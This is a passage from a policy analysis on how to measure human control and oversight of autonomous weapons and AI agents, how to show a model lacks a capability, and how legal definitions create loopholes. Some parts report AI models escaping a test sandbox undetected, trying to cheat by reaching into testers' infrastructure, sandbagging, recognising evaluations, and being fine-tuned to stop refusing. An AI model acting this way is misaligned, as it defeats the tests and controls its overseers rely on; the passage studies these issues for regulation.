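For several years the CCW drafts combined the two ideas. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS draft no longer contained the prohibition and stated only that such judgment and control "is needed" to ensure lawful use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such judgment and control. To enforce a ban like the one in the 2024 version, an inspector would have to prove that control was absent, whereas a duty to ensure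 control, as in the 2025 version, would let the inspector ask a government what it has done to meet that duty.

At the group's final session, states argued about replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel favoured the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Israel wanted people to be able to exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, and regarded human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that armed forces use.

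Norway and Pakistan preferred the older order. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could be read as a machine controlling itself. It also thought judgment should come first, because people decide what the law requires and then use control to carry out that decision.

A proposed sentence in the same paragraph caused a more practical disagreement. It would have let people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the attack's expected effects would be lawful. Pakistan objected that a state could meet this requirement by determining this in good faith before launch, regardless of whether it could then restrain the weapon. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Testers can measure capacity by having operators try to redirect or stop a weapon, but to judge care they would need to know what the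 operators knew and did before a particular attack.

Ireland proposed requiring people to retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway's view was that if the law calls for a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment, and it did not read the proposal as requiring constant control. The ICRC took a similar position. It reads the laws of war as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which need not mean controlling the weapon directly.

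The group adopted the phrase "control and human judgment". When the chair presented the report the following week, he said this was required to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations transcript. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. An inspector can therefore look for both control and human judgment, but the wording doesn't specify how much of either is enough.

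### Which parts of control can inspectors check?

The December 2025 draft also listed practical measures that are much easier to test than the general phrase. States should limit the types of target, duration, geographical area and number of engagements (separate attacks) for a weapon operating by itself. They should ensure that they can deactivate it "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy or disable itself. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission settings significantly without human involvement.

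Limits on time and area matter because together they determine how much can happen that the operator did not foresee. Suppose an average of 0.3 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of a battlefield every hour. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes would meet about one new civilian vehicle, while one that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours would meet about 720. A trial could confirm that each weapon stays within its limits.

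However, a trial couldn't establish whether six hours is too long, because the measures contain no numbers. The ICRC pointed this out at the final session while arguing against weakening the measures further. It added that two of them require only that a user be able to impose limits, and that the user might choose not to.

States also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce the measures with "can include, where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Pakistan opposed letting states choose whichever measures suit them, but accepted the chair's wording, which made the list neither mandatory nor optional. If a government may omit any measure, showing that a weapon has no time limit does not by itself prove a breach.

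The chair's suggestions for the final session left out the limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway called it a very practical measure, since the weapon would need new authorisation after a set number of attacks. The limit is also easy to test. If it is three, testers can present a fourth target and see whether the weapon attacks.

The operator's information is harder to measure. The December draft called for understandable displays, training, and tests that include realistic simulations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In the United Nations transcript of the talks, one delegation had said that such words are difficult because they have separate technical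 meanings, and that what matters is that a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment.

That suggests testing the operator and the weapon together. Testers could describe 20 situations, ask the operator what the weapon will do in each, and then run them. An operator who predicted only 11 correctly would have a poor basis for deciding where to send the weapon, no matter how reliable it was.

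### Do people in the loop exercise control?

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both its crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, but a person made the decision to fire. The operators' console allowed them to refuse, but the British board of inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide and that their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. They also had little information on which to base the decision.

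Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries whose AI industries differ in size. Participants had to identify aircraft in a military scenario. After giving a first answer, they could see advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and change their answers. The experimenters varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be and measured how often participants did so.

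People's reliance on AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be. Two people at the same console could therefore provide quite different amounts of oversight.

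The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment can't show how often trained soldiers make this mistake. Switching answers is sensible when the advice is right, so a test of oversight needs to measure how often people accept wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with help from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

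| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups would have looked almost identical if the system's suggestions had always been right. The difference appeared only when the system made mistakes, which is when oversight is needed. Even the most experienced group wrongly graded more than half of the scans on which the system was wrong. The study was small, but its method could be used for many kinds of AI system.

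These findings are a problem for laws that assume a person will catch a machine's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that an institution should have to show that its proposed oversight works before adopting the algorithm.

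Evidence about AI agents is newer and comes mostly from companies. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent approve 93% of its permission requests. The company was concerned that people stop paying attention when they must approve so many requests. But the figure alone can't establish this, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless.

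Anthropic's study of how long people let Claude Code work on its own also found that supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent proceed without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Oversight therefore appears to decline with experience if an auditor counts approvals, but to increase if the auditor counts interruptions. Experienced users may have stopped checking each step and begun watching for signs of trouble. The auditor would need to know how many serious mistakes each group missed to tell which habit works better.

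Users may also misunderstand their role. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study in which some participants did not realise when they needed to take over from an agent. A button for taking control is of little use to people who don't know when to press it.

### Grading agents by the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy based on what the user does. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, so a developer could offer the same model at any level. The last column of the table gives the evidence an auditor might expect to find.

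| User's role | What the user does | Likely evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work, with help from the agent on request | Frequent instructions from the user |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Steps by both, and changes to each other's work |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent's questions and the user's answers |
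| Approver | Decides on risky steps or ones the agent can't complete alone | Requests, decisions and the time between them |
| Observer | Watches and can stop the agent | Views of the activity log, and any emergency stops |

The scale suits a law about oversight because each role involves different behaviour. But a product's design shows only which role the developer intended the user to have. If the records show that a user approves every request within a second, that person seems to be acting more like an observer than the approver the developer intended.

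Feng and colleagues also suggest testing agents with increasing amounts of help, to find the least user involvement that lets an agent reach a required level of accuracy. This wouldn't show how closely people supervise the agent, since a company may closely watch an agent that needs no help or neglect one that needs a lot. They propose "autonomy certificates" too, in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and its surroundings. The surroundings matter because a level that is safe for sorting photographs might be reckless for handling a hospital's prescriptions.

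In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate autonomy by how far a system can act without outside direction or control, on a six-step scale from no autonomy to full autonomy. Autonomy is one of four parts of an agent's profile, along with efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and its generality.

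The wider profile helps keep a law from covering too many systems. An email filter may delete thousands of messages a day with no one watching, but it can do little else. A law that relied only on missing oversight would cover the filter, but also requiring high efficacy could exclude it. The profile doesn't solve the problem of measuring oversight, though, because an agent capable of full autonomy may work under strict supervision.

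### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. The Act excludes systems that are used only for military purposes. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, the people who oversee it must be able to:

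- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

An auditor can check the last item by pressing the button at different stages of the work. If an agent is halfway through moving 10,000 customer records, a safe state might mean finishing the current record and keeping the originals. An immediate halt could leave the records split between two databases.

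The item on automation bias is a much weaker test. A provider could display a warning about over-reliance on every screen, and users could repeat it word for word and still rely on the system too much. The radiologists' results are a reason to measure behaviour instead, by checking whether users reject wrong suggestions.

Article 14 mostly concerns whether a system's design makes human oversight possible. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-designed system can still go unsupervised if an employer gives one person 20 screens to watch, so an auditor would have to visit the employer as well as the provider.

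The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's logs must identify them. An auditor can easily confirm that two people signed, but how much the second signature adds depends on how independent their judgments are. If each person misses half of the false matches, both will miss only a quarter when their mistakes are unrelated, but they could both miss nearly half when the same convincing photographs mislead them.

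### What could an auditor record?

An auditor could start by measuring the share of an AI agent's actions that a person reviews. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and sends 300 of them to an employee for approval, that share is 15%. Which actions the employee reviews matters more than the percentage, because reviewing 300 bank transfers gives better protection than reviewing 300 spelling corrections.

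An employee who reviews 300 requests in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each. If a typical request takes a minute to read and the records show a typical decision after three seconds, the review is probably nominal. Article 36 (2024) supported a clause in an earlier CCW draft that would have treated weapons with only nominal human input as autonomous, to prevent bad-faith readings of the definition. A long delay is weaker evidence of careful review, because the employee may have been doing something else.

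To measure how many errors the employee catches, the auditor could insert harmless test requests that contain a known fault, as the mammography researchers did. If the employee rejects 12 of 50, the catch rate is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 38%. The auditor must also count how many sound requests the employee rejects, because an employee who rejected 22% of those would hardly be distinguishing good requests from bad ones.

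The catch rate applies only to requests that reach the employee. If faults are equally common among all the agent's actions, an employee who reviews 15% of the actions and catches 24% of the faults in them would stop 3.6% of all faults. If the agent's software sent 90% of the faulty actions for review, the same employee would stop about 22%.

Planting faults more often than they occur in normal work can make people seem more vigilant than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. An audit should therefore plant faults about as rarely as they normally occur. At one fault per 1,000 requests, the auditor would need 50,000 requests to present 50 faults. That would take nearly six months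 at 300 requests a day.

Auditors could test whether an employee can stop the system by running unannounced drills. They would record whether the employee notices a problem, how long the stop takes, and what the agent does in the meantime. Even if all 30 drills succeeded, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The time allowed should depend on how quickly the agent can do harm. A 30-second stop might be quick enough for an agent that drafts contracts but too slow for one that trades shares in milliseconds.

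A law would need to set a threshold for each of these measures, or state how to combine them, before an auditor could conclude that oversight was missing. Oversight would be most clearly missing if nobody reviewed any important action or nobody could stop the system. For an employee who catches 24% of errors, the answer would depend on what "significant" means in the statute.

The same problem affects the criterion in S. 2938 about changes that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". A trained team with good records might easily notice a change that a tired clerk would miss. The prosecutor or regulator would have to specify which people and safeguards the system could supposedly get past, and test it against those.

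An audit result is also valid only while the arrangement that the auditor examined stays in place. If a company passed in March with ten reviewers and cut them to two in June, the March result would no longer describe how people supervised its agent, even if the agent's weights were identical. A statute could require a new audit whenever the company substantially changed its staffing, its approval settings or the agent's workload.

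## Can a test show that a system lacks a capability?

Testers can show that an AI system has a capability by watching it succeed, but they have no equally direct way to show that it lacks one. A failure may mean that the system can't do the task, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. The effort testers make to bring out a system's full ability, called elicitation, can change a result enough to move the system across a legal threshold. A careful tester can certify only that a stated amount of effort did not bring out the capability.

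Showing that a system lacks a capability is particularly hard under S. 2938, which covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" the characteristics of superintelligence. If a system fails every test today, the results address only whether it exhibits those characteristics now. Someone must still estimate what it could do after easy modifications that nobody has made yet.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

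*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, even if nobody has found that prompt. The prompt may ask the model to translate French words like a professional, for example, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the capability itself.

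It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt. S. 2938 also covers abilities that a model would have only after being modified, and no prompt to the unmodified model would reveal those.

A refusal can also look like inability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. Counting refusals as failures would have lowered that success rate to about 16%.

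Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. Neither a pass obtained that way nor an honest failure would have shown whether the model had the skill AISI meant to measure.

### How much elicitation changes results

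Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to quantify these effects in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results for techniques applied after a model's main training, such as giving it a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, or picking the best of many answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it.

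Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. For instance, researchers trained a small model called Toolformer to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of the gains applied to only one kind of task. The models are also long out of date, but more recent measurements still show large effects.

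**Surrounding software.** *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three sets of software on questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, the choice of software changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, excluding runs that crashed because of a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Opus gained more from the better software than Anthropic's two weaker models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software. The comparison is imperfect because one of the three set-ups also had different tools.

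Public leaderboards show a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared entries that used the same model on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 of them with one set of software and 317 with another. Some of this difference is noise, since repeat entries with nominally the same model and software typically differed by 27 problems, but entries with different software typically differed by 78.

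Testers usually limit how many tokens (short chunks of text) a model may read and write during a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' 80% time horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A law with an eight-hour threshold would have covered these models if they were tested with the larger budget, but not with the smaller one.

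A low token limit most distorts measurements of sustained work, which S. 2938 needs. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed limit affects the longest tasks first and makes a system seem worse at them than it is. No model completed one cybersecurity exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow.

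| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
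| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Larger budgets had little room to raise scores on the two software benchmarks because the usual budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more informative because a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. Even so, McFadyen and colleagues caution that a result showing little or no gain applies to their set-up and doesn't rule out gains with other software.

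A system's score also depends on the feedback it gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. A programmer gets this feedback by running the code, whereas a lawyer drafting a contract may wait years for it. Testers should therefore give a system only the feedback it would have in the work the law describes.

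There is good evidence that extra effort eventually stops improving a model's results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on a cybersecurity benchmark, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, found that performance levelled off in every period it studied, and that models with more training scored higher at any given budget. If scores have stopped rising with more tokens and several sets of software give similar results, a failure is much better evidence of a real limit.

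In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI trained the model further to try to find the worst that someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

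Retraining substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model was still generally weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. This is fairly strong evidence of a limit, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and it used the methods available in 2025.

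Such evidence is rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. For most open-weight models, a court applying the phrase "can easily be modified" would have very little evidence to consider.

### What could "easily" mean as a number?

S. 2938 doesn't define "easily". A regulator could measure ease by the cost, working time or skill required. The gpt-oss model is useful for testing these measures because anyone can download and modify it.

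Suppose a modification counts as easy if it costs no more than 1% of the original training. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, so the limit would be $42,000. Training the model to stop refusing would probably count as easy, since some such changes cost only tens of dollars. The million-dollar attack that OpenAI imagined would not, since it would cost about 24% as much as the original training.

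EU guidelines use a similar ratio to decide who has a provider's duties. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on those duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the most dangerous modifications, which remove safety guardrails, need so little compute that they fall below any such threshold. Under S. 2938, a low cost would bring a model inside the definition, so that objection doesn't apply.

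A percentage of training cost can be too large a sum when the model is expensive. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 1% is $10 million, which few people would call easy. It also leaves out running costs, although some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed made each answer about 100 times more expensive.

A limit of ten working days for one engineer would be simple to explain. It would allow enough time to connect gpt-oss to existing software for browsing or running code, and probably to remove its refusals. OpenAI's full attempt would almost certainly exceed the limit, because the researchers had to collect and build specialised training data as well as run the training. But AI agents now do much of this work. If a modification that took an engineer a month in 2025 takes three days in 2027, an unchanged model could come under the definition.

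A modification could count as easy if a competent programmer could make it by following public instructions. People have published versions of many open-weight models that don't refuse requests, so a user of those models only has to download a file. OpenAI's attacker needed strong training infrastructure and expertise in machine learning. The U.S. Senate bill requires testing by teams with "expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", which may imply a higher standard of skill. But that clause concerns attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the definition doesn't refer to it.

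| Reading of "easily" | Adding ready-made software to gpt-oss | Removing its refusals | OpenAI's maximum-effort training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% of training cost | Easy | Easy | Not easy |
| Up to ten working days for one engineer | Easy | Probably easy | Almost certainly not easy |
| Within reach of a competent programmer | Easy | Easy | Not easy |

The readings give the same answer here, but they would give different answers for the billion-dollar model, because a $5 million training run by leading experts would be easy if judged by cost and hard if judged by skill. Fixed amounts would be clearer than a percentage. For example, a statute could cover any change that a competent programmer could make in 20 working days with $50,000 and publicly available tools.

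gpt-oss would not be a superintelligence under any of these readings of "easily". Wallace and colleagues judged that it was not close to a high level of self-improvement and that modest further training was unlikely to bring it much closer. The meaning of "easily" matters most for a system already near the threshold.

### Could a system hide what it can do?

So far, the failures have come from testers who didn't do enough. A system might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to do so, much as Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. In principle, a model could also underperform without its developer intending it, for example if it predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions.

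AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to. The report found no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) by the law firm CMS. Models have become much more capable since then, so this finding doesn't establish whether current models do.

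Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether testers could recover a model's hidden abilities. They trained small language models to do well only when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the ability through further training without the password.

The researchers could often recover most of the hidden performance using good worked examples. Writing code and solving mathematics problems took only a handful of examples, and sometimes just one, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the researchers had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, they could often recover the ability by rewarding right answers. This failed when the model got almost nothing right at the start, because there were too few right answers to reward.

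The results are encouraging for abilities that people also have. They are less encouraging for superintelligence, because nobody could write good examples of work that no person can do, and weak examples left much of the hidden ability undiscovered. The models were also small, and the researchers had hidden the abilities in a simple way.

A system can adapt its behaviour to a test only if it can tell that it is in one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its users. The model may not have been sure of this or acted on it, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often the results were misleading.

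*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recognition of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might mention its suspicion and carry on.

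Testers often learn of such suspicions from the reasoning a model writes down, and this evidence is becoming less complete. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much unwritten reasoning, the absence of written suspicion is weak evidence that the model had none.

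A model's ability to recognise tests weakens conclusions about its tendencies the most. If a model behaves honestly in 1,000 tests that it recognises, testers have learned only how it behaves when it believes it is being tested. This affects the parts of S. 2938 on scheming and loss of control more than its definition of superintelligence.

A low score on an ability test is uncertain evidence that a system lacks the ability, and how uncertain depends on the case. A low score is more convincing if customers who would benefit from better work see the same failures in everyday use, or if the score stays low after further training on good examples. It is less convincing if the developer would prefer that the test not find the ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation the possibility that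 they have more than the company believes.

A model can't solve a problem beyond its ability just by detecting that it is being tested. High scores on the tests of long tasks, breadth and research are therefore still evidence that a system has those abilities, provided that testers have ruled out cheating and memorised answers.

### What a tester can responsibly certify

Two published findings already include some of what a negative finding should report. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tied its conclusion to a level of effort, stating that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity "even with robust fine-tuning". In November 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR dated its observations to 23 September, described its access to the model,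 and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text.

A certificate for legal use would need to go further. Take a criterion of 80% success on 40-hour tasks. A negative finding might read:

> In February 2027, Model X completed 24 of 60 randomly chosen 40-hour tasks. It reached 80% success only on tasks of up to 5 hours. The testers had its weights, tried five sets of software and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, though scores stopped rising at 30 million. They also spent $50,000 and 20 working days on further training. At this level of effort, they found no evidence that the model meets the criterion. This finding expires in February 2028, or sooner if a new technique substantially improves similar models.

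With 24 successes in 60 attempts, the testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate with their set-up was below about 52%. That calculation allows for luck in the choice of tasks, but a better set-up that nobody tried might have a higher success rate. A regulator could check the testers' skill by hiding a known ability in a model and asking them to find it. If they failed, their other negative findings would deserve less trust.

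The safety margin has to be large enough to cover any ability the testers missed. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which precautions begin at a level of ability below the one thought to be dangerous. Model X reliably manages 5-hour tasks, and the legal threshold is 40 hours. Even a sevenfold improvement, like the one AISI found when it raised the token budget, would leave it at 35 hours. A model that managed 10-hour tasks would reach 70 hours with the same improvement and exceed the threshold.

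The expiry date depends on how quickly people find new ways to use an old model. Suppose better software and techniques double the length of task that Model X can complete every year, while its weights stay the same. It would reach the 40-hour threshold after three years. A one-year certificate would expire when the model could complete 10-hour tasks, a quarter of the threshold. S. 2938 already requires the Secretary of Energy to update the plan for permanent oversight at least once a year, so certificates could follow the same timetable.

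Open-weight models need a larger margin, because a certificate's expiry has little practical effect once the weights are public. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it if new tests go badly. OpenAI could not recall the copies of gpt-oss that people had downloaded, so a tester would have had to allow for every modification that anyone might make in later years.

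## How does the wording of a definition create loopholes?

A developer can avoid a legal definition without deceiving testers if the wording leaves out the kind of system it builds. Wording can also cover systems that nobody meant to regulate. Of the two American superintelligence bills, S. 2938 is too narrow because its definition of superintelligence excludes any system that lacks even one of three characteristics. S. 5493 is too broad, since having any one of six traits is enough to bring a system under a ban.

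The choice between "and" and "or" has the largest effect on whether a system meets the definition, but several other drafting choices can also change the result. Negotiators have had to make all of these choices when defining weapons.

### All of the criteria, or any one?

China's 2018 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and the definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 both require a system to meet all of their criteria, and several of those criteria roughly correspond.

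| China's five features | Closest part of S. 2938 |
|---|---|
| It has the means to kill | None |
| No person intervenes during its task | It operates "autonomously" for long stretches |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | It could plausibly get around human control |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | "Substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", loosely |
| It learns and expands its abilities | It can change or improve its own functions |
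| None | It matches or exceeds people across most domains |

A manufacturer that wants to escape a cumulative definition, which applies only to systems with every listed feature, will remove whichever feature is cheapest to remove. China's definition covers only weapons that cannot be shut off, so the manufacturer can add an off switch. The weapon then falls outside the definition even if the radio link to the switch rarely works in combat, and it is as deadly as before.

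Breadth may be the easiest feature for a company to give up to avoid the definition in S. 2938. The company could train a system to be far better than people at mathematics, programming and designing experiments, but poor at everything else. That system might be one of the most dangerous in existence, but it wouldn't match people across "most domains or tasks".

A stop button protects a developer less under S. 2938 than under China's definition. The bill covers changes that "could plausibly circumvent" control, so a button that the system could disable doesn't help. The developer might have more success having an employee approve a daily summary of the work and arguing that the system therefore doesn't operate "autonomously". But the bill also covers AI that somebody could "easily" modify to have the characteristics it describes, and a programmer could probably delete the approval step quickly.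 China's definition has no such clause, so token human control is a much larger loophole there.

The gap in S. 2938 has little effect for now, because developers' duties under that bill depend on training compute. It would matter if a later law used the definition in a ban.

S. 5493 has the opposite problem of being too broad. One of its precursor traits is the capacity to deceive humans. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, partly by bluffing, after training that would have cost less than $150 on rented computers. Bluffing is deception in the ordinary sense of the word, so possessing Pluribus would be an offence on a literal reading. Another trait is a system's capacity to modify its own functions, which might describe a spam filter that retrains itself whenever users correct it.

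A judge could avoid these results by relying on the general definition of a precursor, a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and finding that bluffing at cards doesn't meet it. Another judge might reply that Congress had already settled this by listing deception. The drafters could prevent the dispute by stating whether a listed trait is enough by itself.

### How test errors combine

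The choice between "and" and "or" also changes how often imperfect tests give the wrong verdict. Suppose each test for the three characteristics in S. 2938 detects 90% of the systems that have that characteristic, and the tests' errors are independent. A true superintelligence would then have a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of testing positive on all three. Together, the tests would miss more than a quarter of the systems the definition was meant to cover, even though each test alone misses only 10%.

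Suppose testers check a system for each of the six traits in S. 5493, and each test wrongly reports its trait in 5% of the systems that lack it. If the errors are independent, at least one test would wrongly report a trait in about 26% of systems that have none of the six (1 − 0.95⁶).

The table shows both rules applied to 1,000 hypothetical systems. Ten of them really meet the definition, and the other 990 have none of the characteristics or traits. Under the alternative rule, each of the ten has one trait.

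| Rule | Systems correctly flagged, out of 10 | Systems wrongly flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| All of three criteria | About 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Any one of six criteria | About 9 | About 262 |

Under the alternative rule, about 97% of the flagged systems would be harmless, so a prosecutor who relied on the tests alone would usually charge the wrong people.

Errors in real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Testers who gave a system poor tools would probably underestimate it on all three characteristics. If the misses always coincided, the three tests would jointly detect 90% of true cases instead of 73%. If the false alarms on the six traits always fell on the same systems, the tests would wrongly flag only 5%. A regulator could estimate how much the errors overlap by running every test on systems whose abilities it already knew.

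Drafters can reduce these errors without better tests. A rule that required any two of the six traits would cut false alarms from 26% to about 3%, but it would exempt a system whose only trait was helping people design biological weapons. A regulator could instead confirm each positive result with a second, independent test. This would cut false alarms to about 1.5%, but the chance of detecting a system with a single trait would fall from about 92% to about 81%. Without a second test, the test for each trait would need a false alarm rate below 0.9% to keep the combined rate under 5%.

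### One model or a team of agents?

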